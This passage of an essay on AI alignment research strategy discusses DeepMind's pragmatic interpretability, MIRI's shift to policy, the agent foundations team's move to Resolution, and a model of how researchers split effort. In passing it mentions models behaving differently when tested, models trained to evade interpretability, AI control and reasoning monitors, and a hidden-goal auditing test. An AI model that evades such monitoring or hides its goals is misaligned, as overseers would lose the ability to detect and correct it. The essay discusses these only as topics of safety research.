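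On this scheme, ambitious interpretability is science, and Google DeepMind's new approach is officially engineering. Ngo worried that the new approach would drift into politics. For instance, a method that stops models from behaving differently during tests could help to fix them, or it could mainly supply evidence to convince politicians and company leaders. He also admitted that "given up" was too blunt, and that he meant something closer to giving up on the most fundamental parts of the problem.

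Rohin Shah, whom the team credits with reaching many of its conclusions first, replied that some people believe partial measures, such as AI control and monitoring a model's written reasoning, can greatly reduce the risk. Any of these measures might prevent a catastrophe, although people might not know beforehand that it would. Another commenter didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment and thought a search for a deeper breakthrough might achieve more, or might waste a lot of time.

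Somebody who believes this hasn't given up. They disagree with Ngo about what is needed, and their view doesn't depend on a forecast. Ngo isn't sure whether most engineering work on safety does more good than harm, and thinks relying on it means relying on luck. Shah thinks any part of the field, including the theorists, has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but that the practical work substantially reduces the risk on balance.

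Shah was surprised that Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%. If the outcome could go either way, Shah argued, many ordinary improvements should be able to change it. This is a good argument against someone who thinks practical work is useless, but a weaker one against someone who thinks people can't tell which changes are improvements. Shah mentions that possibility but finds it unlikely, while Ngo seems to hold a moderate version of that view.

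### Who will do the ambitious work?

If Google DeepMind is leaving complete reverse-engineering to others, the work will continue only if others take it up. Leo Gao of OpenAI published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* four days later, though he said it was his own opinion and not necessarily his team's.

Gao compares practical methods to debugging a program with print statements, which give the programmer a few clues at a time and can mislead her. Fully understanding the network would be more like using a debugger, which often shows her at once that several of her assumptions were wrong. He also expects AGI to look very different from current models, and somebody who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working. He says many practical methods will certainly fail at some point, and their users are hoping they will last long enough.

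How long a method has to last depends on the timeline. If AGI arrives in three years, it will probably resemble today's models, as Google DeepMind expects, and a method that nobody fully understands may still work on it. If AGI takes 20 years, the same method would have to keep working through many more changes in how people build AI. A short timeline therefore favours practical work, because there is less time to finish the theory and less need for it. A long timeline strengthens Gao's case in both respects.

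Several readers thought the field needed both approaches. One argued that practical interpretability is limited because developers who use it to correct their models may also train the models to evade it. This reader thought a fuller understanding might overcome that limit and could still arrive in time, since timelines may be longer than a few years and AI may do much of the work. Another doubted that full understanding was possible, because a model contains more detail than any person can hold in mind. That reader still wanted the field to pursue most of the ambitious projects, partly because their results are more likely to apply to very different systems.

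*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a later criticism, suggests that the field could lose the ambitious work without noticing. It distinguishes two measures of success, understanding a model and improving its behaviour, and argues that the second tends to displace the first. Its example is a method in which one language model describes another's internal activity in words. Researchers can't tell which part of the activity led to which part of the description, and the describing model may report thoughts the other model didn't have. The post warns that such methods could do badly on both measures, and it advises researchers to choose one and commit to it.

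If that happened widely, people could keep calling their work interpretability after everyone had stopped trying to understand the networks. Google DeepMind would reply that some practical tests measure understanding. In one, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. That test is hard to pass without learning something about the model, though it doesn't require anything close to a complete explanation.

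### MIRI turns to politics

One reader of Google DeepMind's announcement sensed a mood in the field that timelines are now too short for the real work, so people should do what they can in the time left. The reader proposed trying to lengthen the timelines instead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He soon decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the alignment problem. It concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and on more engineering-heavy research from 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that the 2017 effort had "largely failed".

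In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. Its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast for the arrival of AGI was nine years away, and the mean was 14.6 years.

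MIRI kept some technical research but doubted that it would have time to produce results unless policy provided more. This is a payoff-time argument, but MIRI decided to try to raise S(t) rather than take it as given and look for a faster project, as most people who follow such a rule do.

Slow projects gain the most from extra time. If a political agreement cut the hazard rate from 25% a year to 10%, Project A's value would rise from 0.56 to 0.81, and the slower Project B's from 0.30 to 1.29. So a campaign for more time and a slow research programme make each other more valuable, as long as somebody keeps the programme going.

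MIRI (2024) nevertheless announced in its June newsletter that it was parting ways with its agent foundations team. The leadership had considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided against both. One reader was surprised, arguing that the benefit of a pause in AI development is that people can use the time. Someone at MIRI replied that the leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, but added that it was good, on balance, that such research existed.

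So the forecast was only one reason. A longer timeline would have made MIRI more hopeful about technical research in general, but it might not have saved this team. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. Even with another 50 years, they would rather find ways to make people smarter and leave the problem to those smarter people.

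One MIRI staff member added a dissent to the announcement, arguing that research was what MIRI did best in the medium to long term, and that it should shift towards technical work that could support regulation. Some of the new hiring was for work of this kind. Stewart, who had joined to run MIRI's newsletter, reported in 2024 that a new team was studying the technical side of AI regulation. It had two members and hoped to have between five and eight by the end of the year.

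### What happened to the theorists?

Abram Demski, a member of the agent foundations team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that by August he had been without a job for a little over a month and hadn't found funding. Much of his research time in the first half of the year had gone into discussions about the team's future, and later into grant and job applications.

One supporter drafted an open letter against MIRI's decision because he wanted this research to be ready if AI became able to assist with it. After talking to the team, he decided not to publish the letter because he had come to think the researchers would be better off in their own organisation than in one with little hope for their work. But a network that applied for money on behalf of several former members got only small amounts.

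It took about two years for them to find a new home. Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, announced in 2026 that he, Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni would continue the work at Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment research. They plan to recruit more experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers later. (Not everyone had left MIRI in 2024. A copy of MIRI's staff page from 2026 still lists Eisenstat under research.)

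The team has come back, but not because its members now expect AI to take longer. Gillen writes that their work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that delaying superintelligence is generally a higher priority. He still sees value in adding to the knowledge that alignment will need. The team joined Resolution partly to find out whether AI can speed up its research. Gillen isn't sure how much it will help, and he worried at first that such work might also make AI more capable.

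In 2025, Abram Demski gave a 60% chance of AGI within five years. He also thought that if it didn't come early, it would probably take a long time, which is consistent with his return to theory. A rule requiring results before his median date for AGI would have excluded the whole programme.

Learning that AI was 50 years away would have made little difference to these researchers. They had never judged their programme wrong, and they wanted to continue even though they thought it might be too slow, but they had no employer.

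### How reasonable choices can empty a field

One reader of MIRI's strategy update predicted that it would gain little political influence but would discourage people from technical research. It is hard to know whether it had that effect. But people can also abandon a field without discouraging each other, if each decides separately using the same forecast.

Suppose ten researchers can each do work like Project A or Project B, and returns diminish. The second person to choose either kind of work adds half as much as the first, the third adds a third as much, and so on. This is roughly how Cotton-Barratt's model works, with the benefit growing with the logarithm of the total work.

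At a 25% hazard, the first person to do A adds 0.56. A second would add only 0.28, while the first person to do B adds 0.30, so the second researcher should choose B. If each later researcher also chooses the project where she would add more, seven of the ten do A and three do B. But if each compares the projects as though she were the only one choosing, all ten do A.

| Yearly hazard | Best split | Value of best split | All ten do A | All ten do B | Five do each |
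|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 on A, 6 on B | 4.85 | 2.37 | 3.78 | 4.80 |
| 16.7% | 5 on A, 5 on B | 3.17 | 2.03 | 2.03 | 3.17 |
| 25% | 7 on A, 3 on B | 2.01 | 1.65 | 0.88 | 1.97 |

The cut-off rule does the most damage at a 10% hazard. The median is then 6.6 years away, so ten people who use it as a cut-off all reject B, and together they produce less than half of what they could. The discounting rule is better, but at that hazard all ten would choose B. It correctly ranks the projects by their worth to a person working alone, but it can't be used to decide how many people should work on each.

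When the forecast changes, this becomes a problem for people already at work. If the hazard rises from 10% to 25%, three of the six people on B should move to A. If all six ask only whether A is now the better project, they will all move.

Disagreement gives a field some protection against this. Whichever of these hazards is correct, a split of five and five comes within about 2% of the best result. So if half the researchers expect AI early and half expect it late, and each chooses projects to suit her own forecast, the field does almost as well as it would with a planner, even though half of them are wrong about the hazard. If everybody adopts the same forecast, perhaps after reading the same report, the field loses that protection, even if the new forecast is better than the old ones.

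The timeline also has to be extremely short before everyone should avoid B. If nine people are already doing A, the tenth adds more by choosing B unless the hazard is above about 43% a year, which would put the median 1.2 years away.

The argument for a varied portfolio is weaker when a programme's approach may be unsound. Suppose B is worth 3 only if its approach is sound. At a 25% hazard, the tenth researcher should choose B only if she thinks the chance that it is sound is above 19%. At a 10% hazard, a chance of about 6% is enough. Somebody who accepts the case in AI Frontiers could reasonably give complete reverse-engineering a lower chance than 6%, and then wanting a varied portfolio would be no reason for her to work on it.

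Returns also don't always diminish from the start. Theorists need people who can check their proofs and supervise their students, so a very small group may achieve little. Suppose B produces nothing with fewer than four people and follows the earlier pattern with four or more. At a 25% hazard, putting six people on A and four on B still gives 2.00, more than the 1.65 from putting everybody on A.

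But this arrangement is fragile. If one of the four leaves, perhaps for a better-paid job, the work of the other three loses its value, and they should leave too. If the hazard later falls to 10%, none of them has a reason to return alone, because one person on B would achieve nothing, so somebody has to bring back at least four at once. That is why ending a programme's funding and training is harder to reverse than any one researcher's decision to leave, and why Resolution may achieve more by taking on five theorists together than five separate grants would have.

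### Where are the people and the money?

To apply this, a researcher needs to know how many people are already doing each kind of work, but the available figures are little help. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents work on the practical approach. The category is loose, since the names listed include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers. She would also need a similar count for ambitious work to judge where another researcher is needed more. Google DeepMind finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded, and has only the impression that most people in the field prefer research driven by curiosity.

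Information about funding is better, and it doesn't suggest that funders have abandoned theory. Resolution began in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the alignment theory group Timaeus founded it because they thought alignment was "not on track". They wanted methods that would give people more confidence in the safety of superintelligent systems. According to Resolution, the institute's alignment team had already run a £30 million research programme.

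Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* then reported a much larger sum. NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research* breaks this down into $108 million in base funding and $52 million that depends on hiring targets and computing needs.

Not all of this money is for slow research. Resolution is looking for theorists who agree that alignment has to move quickly and for people to run experiments of moderate size, and it hopes to automate part of the theoretical work. Much of its programme is meant to shorten Project B's payoff time, so that a researcher with a short timeline has less reason to reject it. The grant also can't be converted directly into a number of researchers, because some of it will pay for computing and Resolution's salaries are well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer.

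Resolution has made variety part of its plan. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, discussed its portfolio of neglected research bets in an interview with Reed (2026), recorded that June for the 80,000 Hours podcast. A funder or a large organisation can choose a portfolio in a way a single researcher can't, because it can see several programmes at once and pay enough people to keep each one going.

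A researcher who is thinking of leaving her part of the field can ask how many people would remain, whether they could still supervise a student, and whether any of them is about to leave because of the same forecast. Her departure will hardly affect a project with 60 people, but if she is one of four, it may force the other three to abandon the project too.
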